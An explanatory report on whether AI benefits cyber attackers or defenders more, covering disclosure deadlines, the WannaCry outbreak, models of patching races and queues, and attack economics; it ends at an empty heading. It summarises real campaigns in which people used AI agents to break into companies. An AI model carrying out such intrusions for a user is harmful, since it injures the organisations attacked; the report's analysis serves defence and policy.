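# AI and cybersecurity: whether attackers and defenders gain equally, and why old technology is most exposed

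## How software flaws are found, fixed and attacked

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computers, and the data and services that depend on them, from people who have no right to use them. Much of it concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that let someone do what the owner did not allow, such as reading confidential records or taking control of a machine over the internet. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability. Programmers create vulnerabilities by mistake, and security researchers and attackers hunt for them. To fix one, the software's maker issues a patch, which the owner of every affected machine then has to install.

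Until a few years ago, nearly all the work of finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws took skilled people. Capable AI models now find flaws, write exploits and draft fixes, so attack and defence both become easier. Specialists disagree about whether the two effects cancel out, and the balance may differ between a technology company that can update its machines overnight and a hospital whose scanners run an operating system from 2001.

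### From a mistake in code to an installed fix

A vulnerability starts as a mistake in code that ships with a product, and it may go unnoticed for years. An attacker who finds it first has a major advantage, because the maker does not know that it needs a fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before the maker has released a fix, so even owners who install every update on the day it appears are exposed.

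A well-meaning researcher who finds a flaw first usually reports it privately to the software's maker. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has described one such report, about a flaw that Claude found in the Firefox browser. One researcher confirmed the flaw on a separate machine running the latest Firefox, and two colleagues confirmed it again. The team then reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, with a patch that Claude had written and the team had checked. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

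Secrecy protects users at this stage only while nobody else finds the flaw and nobody leaks it. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, doesn't share its reports with third parties by default, partly because it has seen wider sharing raise the risk of leaks. Meanwhile, the software's maker has to reproduce the problem, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and test it.

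Releasing the fix protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can study what the patch changed and learn that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. Project Zero found that attackers do this routinely and soon have the full details, even when the maker and the researcher try to withhold them. Anyone can read the code of open-source software, so the team regards a public change to that code as usually equivalent to announcing the flaw, whether or not the developers label it a security matter. From this point the flaw is a known vulnerability, meaning that it is public and usually has a fix available.

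Patch lag is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system. Time to exploit is the time until the first known use of the flaw in an attack. Some sources measure it from the flaw's disclosure and others from the release of the fix, so their figures are not always comparable. If a system's patch lag is longer than the time to exploit, attackers start using the flaw before the owner installs the fix.

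Several things can lengthen patch lag. One is remediation capacity, which is how many flaws an organisation can check and fix in a given time, including testing and deploying the fixes. Another is the supply chain. Many products contain software from other companies, so a fix may have to pass from the company that wrote the faulty part to the company that sells the product before it reaches customers. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, notes that the user's problem ends only when they download and install the update. Users of unsupported software, for which the maker no longer issues security fixes, may never receive one.

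### The 90-day convention

A researcher who reports a flaw has to decide when to publish the details. Under an older practice, coordinated disclosure, the software's maker set the date. Project Zero's researchers had worked that way for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never arrived. The team therefore adopted a deadline of 90 days from the report, after which it published the details whether or not a fix existed. If the fix came in time, the team's later rules delayed publication until 30 days after the fix's release so that users could install it. A maker who was nearly ready could get 14 more days, and flaws already under attack had a deadline of seven days. By July 2025 the team had set the 90-day deadline on 2,131 flaws that makers had fixed or were still working on, and it had published only 95 of them without a patch.

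Project Zero has defended publishing unfixed flaws on the grounds that a typical report covers only one part of what an attacker needs, and that anyone able to build the rest could have found another way in. That defence depends on the work needed to turn a report into a working attack, which AI models have reduced. The team has nevertheless decided to publish sooner. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced in November that the team would publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it: 90 for now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. The team's reasoning is that attackers with AI are now more likely to find the same flaw during the wait, so keeping it secret gives less protection. The team chose to shorten the wait in steps after software makers it consulted warned that an immediate cut would put unfixed flaws into attackers' hands.

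Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Anthropic thinks the old window was based on two assumptions that no longer hold: that fixes move at human speed and that two parties would rarely find the same bug independently. For software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure, the company will instead agree a timetable with the maker.

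The two policies differ on how soon after a fix the full technical details can be published. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally keeps a 30-day wait after a patch, to give users time to install it. Project Zero has dropped its similar wait. Under its old rule, the details of a flaw fixed on day 85 came out on day 115; now they come out on day 90. Silvanovich argues that the wait had stopped protecting anyone, since attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, and that it gave a false sense of secrecy. If that is right, withholding the details does little to protect an organisation that installs late, because it is exposed from the day the fix comes out.

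### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a piece of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands money), hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The UK's National Audit Office gives these figures in *Investigation* (2017), its report on how the attack affected the National Health Service in England. The exploits WannaCry used were stolen from the US National Security Agency, according to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017).

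Microsoft had released the fix, MS17-010 (2017), two months before the attack, so it was not a zero-day. It is unclear who told the company about the flaw. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) noted that the March updates carried a long list of credits to researchers but named no one for this flaw. Public warnings soon followed the fix, including *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A month later, CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) reported that a group had put a large set of attack tools on the internet.

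| Date in 2017 | Days after the fix | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 0 | Microsoft releases the fix for supported versions of Windows |
| 16 March | 2 | The US government urges users to install it |
| 17 March | 3 | NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, alerts English hospitals |
| 14 April | 31 | The Shadow Brokers, an anonymous group, publish the stolen exploit |
| 28 April | 45 | NHS Digital sends a second alert |
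| 12 May | 59 | WannaCry breaks out |

Mass exploitation began 59 days after the fix was released and 28 days after the exploit became public. The true time to exploit may well be shorter, since whoever held the tool could have used it quietly before the mass attacks. Owners who had automatic updates switched on had been safe since March.

Many English hospitals had not installed the fix. The WannaCry ransomware locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and related services, and at 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts were not infected but still suffered disruption, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,494. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled, and five hospitals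 sent emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient. The disruption could have been worse if a security researcher had not triggered a shut-off mechanism on the evening of the attack, which stopped the ransomware from locking more machines.

Old software was only part of the cause. NHS Digital told the auditors that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The trusts had not installed the available fix, so the patch lag on those machines was at least 59 days. More than 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7, so most infections would be on that version even if each older machine was at higher risk, and the count cannot be used to compare how dangerous the versions were. The Department of Health did not know who had acted on the alerts because it had no formal way of checking. NHS Digital had assessed security on site at 88 trusts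 before the attack, and none had passed.

About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP. Microsoft had ended support for most XP machines in 2014, according to Engadget's *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight 'WannaCrypt' attacks (updated)* (2017), so the March fix did not reach them. Some MRI scanners ran XP, and hospitals could not update these themselves. They had to wait for the scanner vendors, whose support was often poor, NHS bodies told the auditors. On the day of the outbreak, Microsoft gave all XP users a fix that it would otherwise have kept for customers with special support contracts. Owners of unsupported software can't rely on this happening again, since Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) called the step "highly unusual".

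Larger trusts fared worse. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 employed more staff than the median trust. The auditors had limited evidence on why, but some trusts told them that mergers had left a mixture of Windows versions, some of them unsupported, that was hard to manage. A collection of old systems like this, often varied, customised, poorly documented or unsupported, is called a legacy estate. WannaCry also spread by itself through large Windows networks. Better management of the firewalls facing the internet would have guarded even unpatched organisations against infection. Trusts could also have disconnected their XP scanners from the network, although staff would then have had to move results by hand.

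### What AI changes

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now help find flaws and help attackers exploit them after a patch is released. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, by 2 November 2026 Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software within about a year. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 629. Models can also draft patches. Once a patch is out, models help attackers turn it into a working exploit so quickly that Silvanovich considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume this takes zero days. On that assumption, a repeat of WannaCry would not require an exploit stolen from an intelligence agency. The trusts that had not patched after 59 days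 would have been open to attack for all 59, instead of the 28 that followed the leak.

The dispute over who gains from AI involves three claims: AI makes intrusion easier, it also strengthens defence, and organisations with old technology benefit least from the better defence and suffer most from the easier attacks.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that there have always been far more vulnerable organisations than trained people to attack them, and that AI can stand in for the missing people. Attackers also have a long-standing advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all. But any given system has a finite number of flaws, and a defender with enough automated labour might fix most of them. Murphy and Stone think it conceivable that companies like Google will soon have automated agents search all the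 software they rely on and repair it before release. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation by the US scientific academies, expects attackers to have the advantage in the near term, with a fundamentally stronger defence possible later given sustained investment.

Old systems are exposed partly because fixes still have to be installed. If a model finds and fixes a flaw in an afternoon but a hospital takes two months to install the fix, the hospital remains vulnerable in the meantime, and the patch may increase the danger if attackers read it. The National Academies' experts observe that deploying patches is harder to speed up than an attacker's work, since it takes coordination across teams and careless haste can break things. Murphy and Stone use "trailing-edge" for the organisations most at risk, which rely on old software, have few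 security staff and patch slowly. WannaCry suggests that slow patching deserves as much attention as old software. Murphy and Stone partly accept the counter-argument that some of what the best defenders do also protects everyone else, such as people who use Apple's devices or companies that run their services on Google's machines. But they respond that many of these customers also run enough of their own software and infrastructure to need their own defences.

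## Models of what happens when both sides speed up

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is a question about the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to hold off a given amount of spending by an attacker. The idea comes from the study of war between states, where a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. Many scholars think attackers have the advantage in computer security, but there is no consensus. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments for each side from the literature and considered how AI might affect each argument. Lohn identified 44 expected effects but reached no overall verdict, because AI strengthens some of the arguments and weakens others.

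Simple mathematical models also can't settle whether attackers and defenders gain equally, but they show that the answer depends largely on how quickly system owners install fixes.

### One success against many stages

Attackers need only one success, and a failed attempt usually does them little harm. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, add that attackers can tolerate more error from AI than defenders can. An attacker whose AI-written exploit fails can rerun it or move on to another victim, but a faulty AI-written patch can take down a working system, so someone has to check it first. Lohn gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024. A model that is right nine times in ten may therefore be useful to an attacker long before a hospital would let it patch machines unattended.

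Defenders have advantages of their own. They choose what software to run and how to configure it, and they can log nearly everything that happens on their networks. They can also run the largest AI models they can afford on their own code and data. An intruder has to run a model on the victim's machines or send the data to one elsewhere, and either can reveal the intrusion. This advantage doesn't apply to open-source software, which attackers can search for flaws on their own machines. It also requires the code and the logs, and a hospital with a twenty-year-old scanner may have neither.

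*Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says earlier AI helped defenders by scaling up their work and responding to attacks in real time, but warns that frontier models may help attackers more. An essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, is more optimistic about large organisations. Bigger networks produce more data to analyse, and AI models tend to do better with more data, so the essay predicts that automation will change least where states attack wealthy, well-staffed targets. If that is right, organisations with the least data and the fewest staff benefit least from the same technology.

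Attackers also have to get through several stages, and defenders can catch them at any one. This is consistent with the slogan that attackers need only one success, because attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose an attack has five stages and the defender has a 50% chance of catching the intruder at each. On average, one attempt in 32 gets through. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 100 has a 96% chance.

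Cheaper attempts help the attacker in this example, but the defender can offset the fivefold increase by catching intruders 64% of the time at each stage instead of 50%, because the improvements multiply across stages. A defender with a single layer would have to cut the intruder's chance of getting past it to roughly a fifth of what it was. Real attempts also aren't independent. Lohn points out that a failed attack can reveal the attacker's methods and that defenders share what they learn, so more attacks give defenders more to learn from.

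Guo and colleagues conclude that attackers will gain more in the short term, partly because most defensive capabilities are also offensive ones. A tool that finds flaws for a software maker will find them for an attacker too. They also point to slow repair, citing an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy a fix. Their review of what AI models could do in early 2025 is badly out of date, but these arguments don't depend on it. In the longer run, they think defenders could gain the advantage by using AI to remove most flaws or to write software with mathematical proofs of security.

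Lohn is more hopeful about speed because attackers are already fast, so defenders may have more room to improve, especially in installing fixes. The 471-day figure also concerns installation. Defenders could gain a great deal where AI does speed up this step, but they may gain very little where something other than labour holds it up.

### Searching a finite stock of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. In their model a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes every one it finds. The attacker is left with the flaws that the defender missed. On average there are

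A × (N − D) / N

of these. Garfinkel and Dafoe call them zero-days, whether or not the attacker has used them yet.

In their example, a system has ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, since the two sides will probably find different ones. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. After that the number falls, to 1.6 when each side finds eight and to zero when each finds all ten. Extra effort on both sides therefore favours attack until each has found half the flaws, and defence after that.

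Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. An invader can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so doubling its length makes it far more than twice as useful. Similarly, when defenders have found only a few flaws, attackers have plenty of others to choose from. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws as defenders, so hunting for flaws does little to hinder attackers. The model's results are consistent with Rescorla's argument at low levels of effort but not at high ones.

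Better search tools have the same effect in the model as more effort, so AI should help attackers until it can find most of the flaws in a system, and help defenders after that. This depends on the stock of flaws running out, which is possible in the model because no new ones appear during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win decisively in the long run if defenders find a large majority of flaws, and find them faster than programmers add new ones. AI that writes a lot of careless code would make that outcome less likely.

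They also assume that the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other finds. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may well find the same flaws, which favours the defender, who fixes them. Guo and colleagues suspect that randomness in AI output will instead lead the two sides to different flaws. More overlap seems more likely, because Project Zero and Anthropic expect it and find flaws with AI every week, whereas Guo and colleagues offer only a hypothesis.

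Yet Project Zero and Anthropic treat overlap as a danger. The difference comes from timing, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out. The model has a single round, so it doesn't matter who finds a flaw first. In practice, an attacker who finds a flaw a month before the fix comes out can use it for that month.

The model also assumes that a flaw is closed everywhere as soon as the defender knows about it, which doesn't happen in a hospital. If an owner never installs patches, attackers can use the flaws they found themselves, plus any that defenders found, if they can work those out from the patches. Defenders' finds can therefore make that owner less safe. With ten flaws and five finds on each side, this comes to 7.5 usable flaws on average, compared with 2.5 for an owner who installs every fix immediately. Once each side finds all ten, the up-to-date owner has no open flaws, while the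 other has ten that attackers know about.

### A race between the exploit and the patch

Most owners eventually install fixes, so their risk depends on how long they take. In a simple model of one flaw in one system, there is a fixed chance each day that an attacker exploits the flaw and a fixed chance that the owner installs the fix. The waiting times then follow exponential distributions. The exploit rate e and the patch rate p each equal one divided by the average waiting time. As long as neither event has happened, the chance that the exploit comes first is e/(e + p).

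If attackers take an average of 60 days to exploit a flaw and defenders take an average of 30 to patch it, the rates are 1/60 and 1/30 per day, and the attacker acts first one time in three.

| What changes | Average days to exploit | Average days to patch | Attacker's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 30 | 1/3 |
| Both sides become ten times faster | 6 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Exploitation alone becomes ten times faster | 6 | 30 | 5/6 |
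| Exploitation and a third of the patching work become ten times faster | 6 | 21 | 7/9 |
| No patch ever comes | 6 | never | tends to 1 |

If both sides speed up equally, the effects cancel. The row with the 21-day patch shows why this may be hard to achieve. If writing the fix takes 10 of the 30 days, and testing and installing it take the other 20, then AI that makes only the writing ten times faster shortens the whole process to just 21 days. The attacker still wins almost as often as against a defender without AI.

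For a device that gets no fixes, the exploit rate affects only how soon the attacker wins. If an exploit takes 60 days on average, the attacker has a 63% chance of having one within 60 days, and cutting the average to six days gives the same chance within six.

Under the formula, faster exploitation oddly seems to harm quick patchers more than slow ones, because the slow ones were already losing most races. If patching takes 471 days, the hospital average, instead of 30, the attacker wins 89% of races at the old exploitation pace of 60 days and 99% at the new pace of six. An organisation that patches in three days goes from losing 5% of races to losing 33%.

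But hospitals don't suffer a break-in for every flaw they leave open. The formula assumes that an attacker turns up for every flaw in every system, whereas the shortage of skilled attackers that Murphy and Stone describe has given slow organisations some protection. If AI ends that shortage, organisations that have been losing these races on paper for years could suffer more break-ins.

### Queues of unfixed flaws

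A software flaw may have to wait while the security team works on others. Several papers from 2026 study this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as arriving in a queue and staying there until a defender patches them or an attacker exploits them. The model represents AI as a number that multiplies the rates.

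In Yun and colleagues' example, five flaws arrive per unit of time, the defender can patch 2.5, and the exploitation rate rises with the number of open flaws. The result is 2.06 exploits per unit of time. Multiplying every rate by four leaves the typical queue length and the attackers' share of the flaws unchanged, but exploits also rise fourfold, to 8.24. The paper's introduction describes growth under equal scaling as faster than proportional, but in this example it is proportional. Exploits do rise faster than that when AI helps only the attack side, reaching 13.23, more than six times the starting figure.

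Over the long run, every flaw that enters the queue must leave it through a patch or an exploit. If five arrive and the defender can patch at most 2.5, at least 2.5 must end in an exploit, which is more than the reported 2.06. By the same reasoning, the other two cases should come to at least 10 and 17.5. With these corrections, exploits still rise fourfold under equal scaling and about sevenfold when only the attack side gets AI, but the exact figures are only illustrations.

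The correction also makes it easier to see that exploits rise because flaws arrive faster than the defender can patch them and the model assumes that every unpatched flaw ends in an exploit. In the attack-only case, attackers exploit each open flaw four times as fast, but four times as many flaws also arrive. If the flow stayed at five and only the speed of exploitation increased, there would still be about 2.5 exploits per unit of time. The defender would patch as many flaws as before, and attackers would exploit the rest sooner. New flaws also keep arriving indefinitely in this model, whereas in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model they eventually run out.

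Spare patching capacity greatly reduces the number of exploits. In another example, with 100 flaws arriving per unit of time, Yun and colleagues report 6.79 exploits when patching capacity just matches arrivals and 0.29 when it is double. But keeping the same share of wins does little to help an organisation that has to recover from four times as many break-ins, unless it can also recover four times as fast.

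Only the defence side of this model rests on data. Yun and colleagues fitted a more general version of the queue to 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects, using the dates when each flaw came to light and was fixed. After they split 2016 to 2024 into periods with different arrival and patching rates, the model closely reproduced the number of flaws open at any time. The data also count against the simple race's assumption that the chance of a patch is the same every day. Very long delays were far more common than an exponential distribution allows, so some flaws stay open much longer than the average would suggest.

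*Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) fitted the same kind of queue to open-source data and to a logistics company's security tickets. It estimated the people and effort behind the repairs from the dates alone, with 91–96% accuracy. It had no data on exploitation, so it could not estimate the attack side. Yun and colleagues assumed the exploit rates and AI multipliers in their example. The open-source dates also stop when a project fixes its own code, so they leave out the time users take to install the fix, which is the delay that matters most for old systems.

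### When attackers attract more attackers

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, consider attackers who attract others, as might happen when word of a usable flaw spreads. They measure risk by the number of times a flaw is exploited before the defender patches it. The defender has to discover the flaw and then work through a queue of patches. Meanwhile, each active attacker attracts new ones at one rate, and exploits the flaw and leaves at another. The attackers' net growth rate is the first rate minus the second.

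The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the defender's discovery rate and spare patching capacity (the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive) are both higher than this growth. Cosandal and colleagues start from a system that meets this condition and then double both sides' AI capabilities. The table shows the result, along with what their formula gives if every rate in the model doubles.

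| Case | Attackers' net growth | Defender's discovery rate | Spare patching capacity | Exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Twice the AI capability on both sides | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | no finite average |
| Twice every rate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

Doubling AI capability on both sides breaks the condition because it doesn't double every rate. Cosandal and colleagues double the rates at which attackers arrive and attract one another, and the rates at which the defender discovers and patches flaws. They don't change the rate at which new flaws appear or the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and leaves. The attraction rate therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.80 while the departure rate stays at 0.25, so the attackers' net growth nearly quadruples. Patching keeps up easily because the defender's capacity grows and the number of flaws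 to patch doesn't, but discovery only doubles and falls behind. If every rate doubles, attackers again exploit each flaw 34 times, but in half the time, which agrees with Yun and colleagues' result for equal scaling.

Whether equal progress is safe therefore depends on how "equal" is defined. AI seems unlikely to speed up the recruitment of attackers without also making each one work faster, or to leave the supply of new flaws unchanged. Cosandal and colleagues made these assumptions to isolate the effect of AI, and they chose the rates themselves rather than fitting them to data.

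An infinite average is also less alarming than it sounds, because most flaws in the model are exploited a limited number of times. A few stay open so long and attract so many attackers that they make the average infinite. This result requires an endless supply of attackers, and in a version of the model where attackers lose interest over time, the average stays finite.

A defender can fix flaws only as fast as the slower of discovery and patching allows. With a fixed budget for the two, the defender does best by matching the discovery rate to the spare patching capacity. An organisation that can't patch flaws largely wastes the money it spends on AI to find them. Unsupported software gets no patches, so finding more of its flaws doesn't get them fixed.

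### When findings outrun repairs

Finding flaws faster can also cause problems for defenders. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models an organisation whose software contains hidden flaws. Programmers keep adding flaws while AI tools search for them. Valid findings join a backlog, which grows whenever they arrive faster than the organisation can work through them.

A hypothetical team that receives 20 valid findings a week and can fix 50 will keep up until its tools find flaws 2.5 times as fast. At eight times the original speed, it receives 160 findings a week and its backlog grows by 110 a week. The number of findings may fall as fewer old flaws remain to be found, but new mistakes will still set a minimum workload. Faghani's model therefore includes both a shrinking stock of old flaws and a continuing supply of new ones. It also assumes that overloaded teams get worse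 at identifying urgent flaws, so dangerous ones wait behind trivial ones.

In Faghani's equations, a hidden flaw poses no danger until someone discovers it and it enters the backlog, so faster discovery almost automatically raises the risk. But a longer list of known flaws needn't make an organisation less safe, since the flaws were already there. The assumption fits a publicly known flaw, which attackers can learn about at once. It overstates the danger of a flaw that the defender finds and keeps private while working on a fix, and understates the danger of one that an attacker has already found.

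Faghani also simulated how a compromise spreads through 260 connected systems, including a few hubs with many connections, when AI makes the discovery of flaws eight times faster. One defence was to double the capacity for fixing flaws. Another was segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. In the simulation, segmentation weakened the connections between systems by 60%.

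The overall risk score, where lower is better, was 0.657 with doubled fixing capacity, 0.828 with segmentation and 0.623 with both. Faster fixing did much better than segmentation, and adding segmentation to it helped only a little. This conflicts with the claim in the paper's abstract that segmentation can limit the spread more effectively than faster fixing in networks with hubs. Faster fixing also did better on the simulation's score for the largest connected cluster of compromised systems, which was 0.838 with neither defence, 0.790 with segmentation and 0.587 with faster fixing.

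The ranking may not hold in real organisations. Faghani did not fit the simulation to any real network, and doubling a team's output and weakening connections by 60% could have very different costs. The simulated conditions are also harsh for defenders, since even with both defences, attackers needed an average of only 2.4 of the 70 time steps to compromise a fifth of the organisation, weighted by importance. That may be too little time for a defence that slows intruders down to show much benefit.

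More capacity to fix flaws also helps only where a fix exists. Doubling a hospital's security team would not have produced a patch for its Windows XP scanners, but disconnecting them from the network would at least have kept WannaCry from reaching them.

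## Why cheaper attacks reach organisations that used to be ignored

An organisation that is slow to patch its software is harmed only if someone attacks it. Many attackers are criminals who want money, and they profit on average when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of trying. Skilled labour used to make up most of that cost.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting $20,000 out of a small company. An attempt is worth $1,000 on average. If it takes $5,000 of a specialist's time, the attacker expects to lose money and leaves the company alone. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $200, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the company's defences are no worse than before.

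| Cost of one attempt | Average profit in the example | Lowest chance of success that pays, for a $20,000 gain | Smallest gain that pays, at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | −$4,000 | 25% | $100,000 |
| $200 | $800 | 1% | $4,000 |

A company can also escape attack when attacking it would be profitable, because skilled attackers have limited time and spend it on richer targets. Irregular, which tests the hacking skills of AI models, calls this attacker scarcity in *Offense at Scale*. Its example is a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion however weak its defences. AI agents weaken this protection too, since an attacker who can run hundreds of them at once doesn't have to choose between the small company and the large one.

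### Murphy and Stone's argument

Murphy and Stone think many organisations have made a similar calculation about defence. Trained attackers were scarce, partly because legal software jobs pay well for the same skills, and the threat of prison deterred some of the rest. An organisation could therefore usually spend little on security without suffering a serious attack, so its managers saw no reason to raise the budget. Organisations also don't bear the full cost of a breach. If criminals use a customer's stolen details to commit fraud, much of the loss falls on the customer.

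The evidence that organisations reason this way is indirect. Murphy and Stone infer it from low spending, the sharp increases that tend to follow an attack, and surveys such as one by the UK government, in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. But low spending could also come from a lack of money or inertia. Equifax, an American credit agency, was an obvious target, and its own audit had found eight weaknesses in how it managed patches. It still hadn't properly fixed them when attackers took the records of about 148 million people in 2017. Murphy and Stone accept that gridlock explains some of the neglect. An organisation that neglects security only because it has weighed the costs and risks should spend more as attacks increase, but one like Equifax may fail to do so.

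They expect AI to expose more organisations to attack in three ways. Agents can do work that needed a person at each stage of an attack, so attackers can handle more targets. People without much training can also attempt attacks. And investigators may find it harder to identify attackers, because they rely on clues such as reused code and working hours, and an agent can write new code and work around the clock. More people may attempt attacks if they are less likely to be caught.

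This can happen even if AI helps attackers no more than defenders. In the example above, the company would have to cut the attacker's chance of success from 5% to below 1% to make a $200 attempt unprofitable again. AI may well make that improvement cheaper, but somebody still has to buy the tools, fit them to the company's systems and act on what they find. A company that does none of these things faces the cheaper attacks with its old defences. The average balance between attack and defence is therefore a poor guide to the risk for organisations that were relying on attackers to ignore them.

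Murphy and Stone think it is risky for such an organisation to wait until attackers arrive before spending the money, because security staff are already scarce and many organisations would be trying to hire them at once. Reform is also slow. Equifax had spent two years on a modernisation plan before the breach and had still missed several of its main goals.

### Rare software

Rarity has given old and unusual systems some protection. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. Much of that cost is the same whether a program has a thousand users or a million, because an attacker has to understand the program before finding flaws in it. If studying a program costs $20,000 and each victim yields $10, the attacker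 needs 2,000 victims to break even, but only 50 if the cost falls to $500.

Well-meaning researchers have neglected rare software for similar reasons. Finding a flaw in a famous product can earn them a reputation and a large reward, while a small project may not have anyone to receive the report. Rare programs may therefore contain flaws that are easy to find but that nobody has looked for. This matters for organisations whose old systems include software they wrote or heavily customised for themselves. An attacker can use a flaw in such software against only one victim, and the money from that attack has to cover the cost of the whole search. That cost therefore has to fall a long way before an attacker will bother.

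Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on 200 Chrome browser extensions, small add-on programs with fewer than 1,000 users each. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since overtaken by newer models, to look for flaws. It reported problems in 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them by hand, three of high severity. The model cost $270 to run, or about $14 per confirmed flaw. When the researchers reported the flaws, only one developer replied, and that developer fixed the extension. Low-cost searches by well-meaning people do little to protect software if its developers don't respond to reports.

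The $14 excludes the researchers' labour, and the model could not build working exploits. Carlini and colleagues considered such attacks too expensive at the time because each extension had so few users. Extensions were also an easy test because they are short and anyone can read their code. Much old software comes without readable code, so it is harder to study.

However, a flaw can be worth more to an attacker than the number of users suggests. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that infrastructure often depends on barely maintained components, and that an intruder who gets in through one may be able to reach more sensitive systems. They have not measured how often this happens. For example, a hospital's old scanner might hold little that a criminal could sell, but be connected to a network that the hospital would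 pay a great deal to recover.

### Have attacks become cheaper?

The fall in labour costs was largely a forecast when Murphy and Stone wrote in 2025, but there is now direct evidence for it. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a hacker who began using AI agents in late September to break into e-commerce sites in four countries. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated that it had used about $5,000 worth of AI.

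That comes to about $4 per attempt and $50 per success, with roughly one attempt in 12 succeeding. These figures leave out the hacker's time and any other expenses, but even a very small gain per victim would cover the cost of the AI. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, so it is unclear whether the campaign made money.

The campaign is weaker evidence that attackers have moved on to organisations they used to ignore. Its victims included the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, although two smaller businesses also confirmed break-ins. The affected systems may still have been neglected ones. The appliance company SharkNinja told Reuters that the hacker had reached a standalone site with product support information, and Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier. Large companies can have neglected systems that weren't worth a day of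 an expert's time to attack, and cheap attacks reach those too.

There is also some evidence that less skilled people can now carry out attacks. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* covers an investigation by OALABS, a group of security researchers, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions of an attacker's work with AI agents. The attacker, who mostly gave vague requests and left the technical work to Claude, breached at least 14 companies.

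A few cases can't show how common this is. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels to look for wider changes. They found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill needed to take part. Unskilled users gained little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had, and most of the programming benefit went to people who could already program. The study came out in March, before the strongest models of 2026, and it leaves out organised crime groups and states. It is still the best evidence on ordinary cybercriminals up to that point, and it suggests that a wider pool of attackers was then mostly a prediction.

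### Fear of governments

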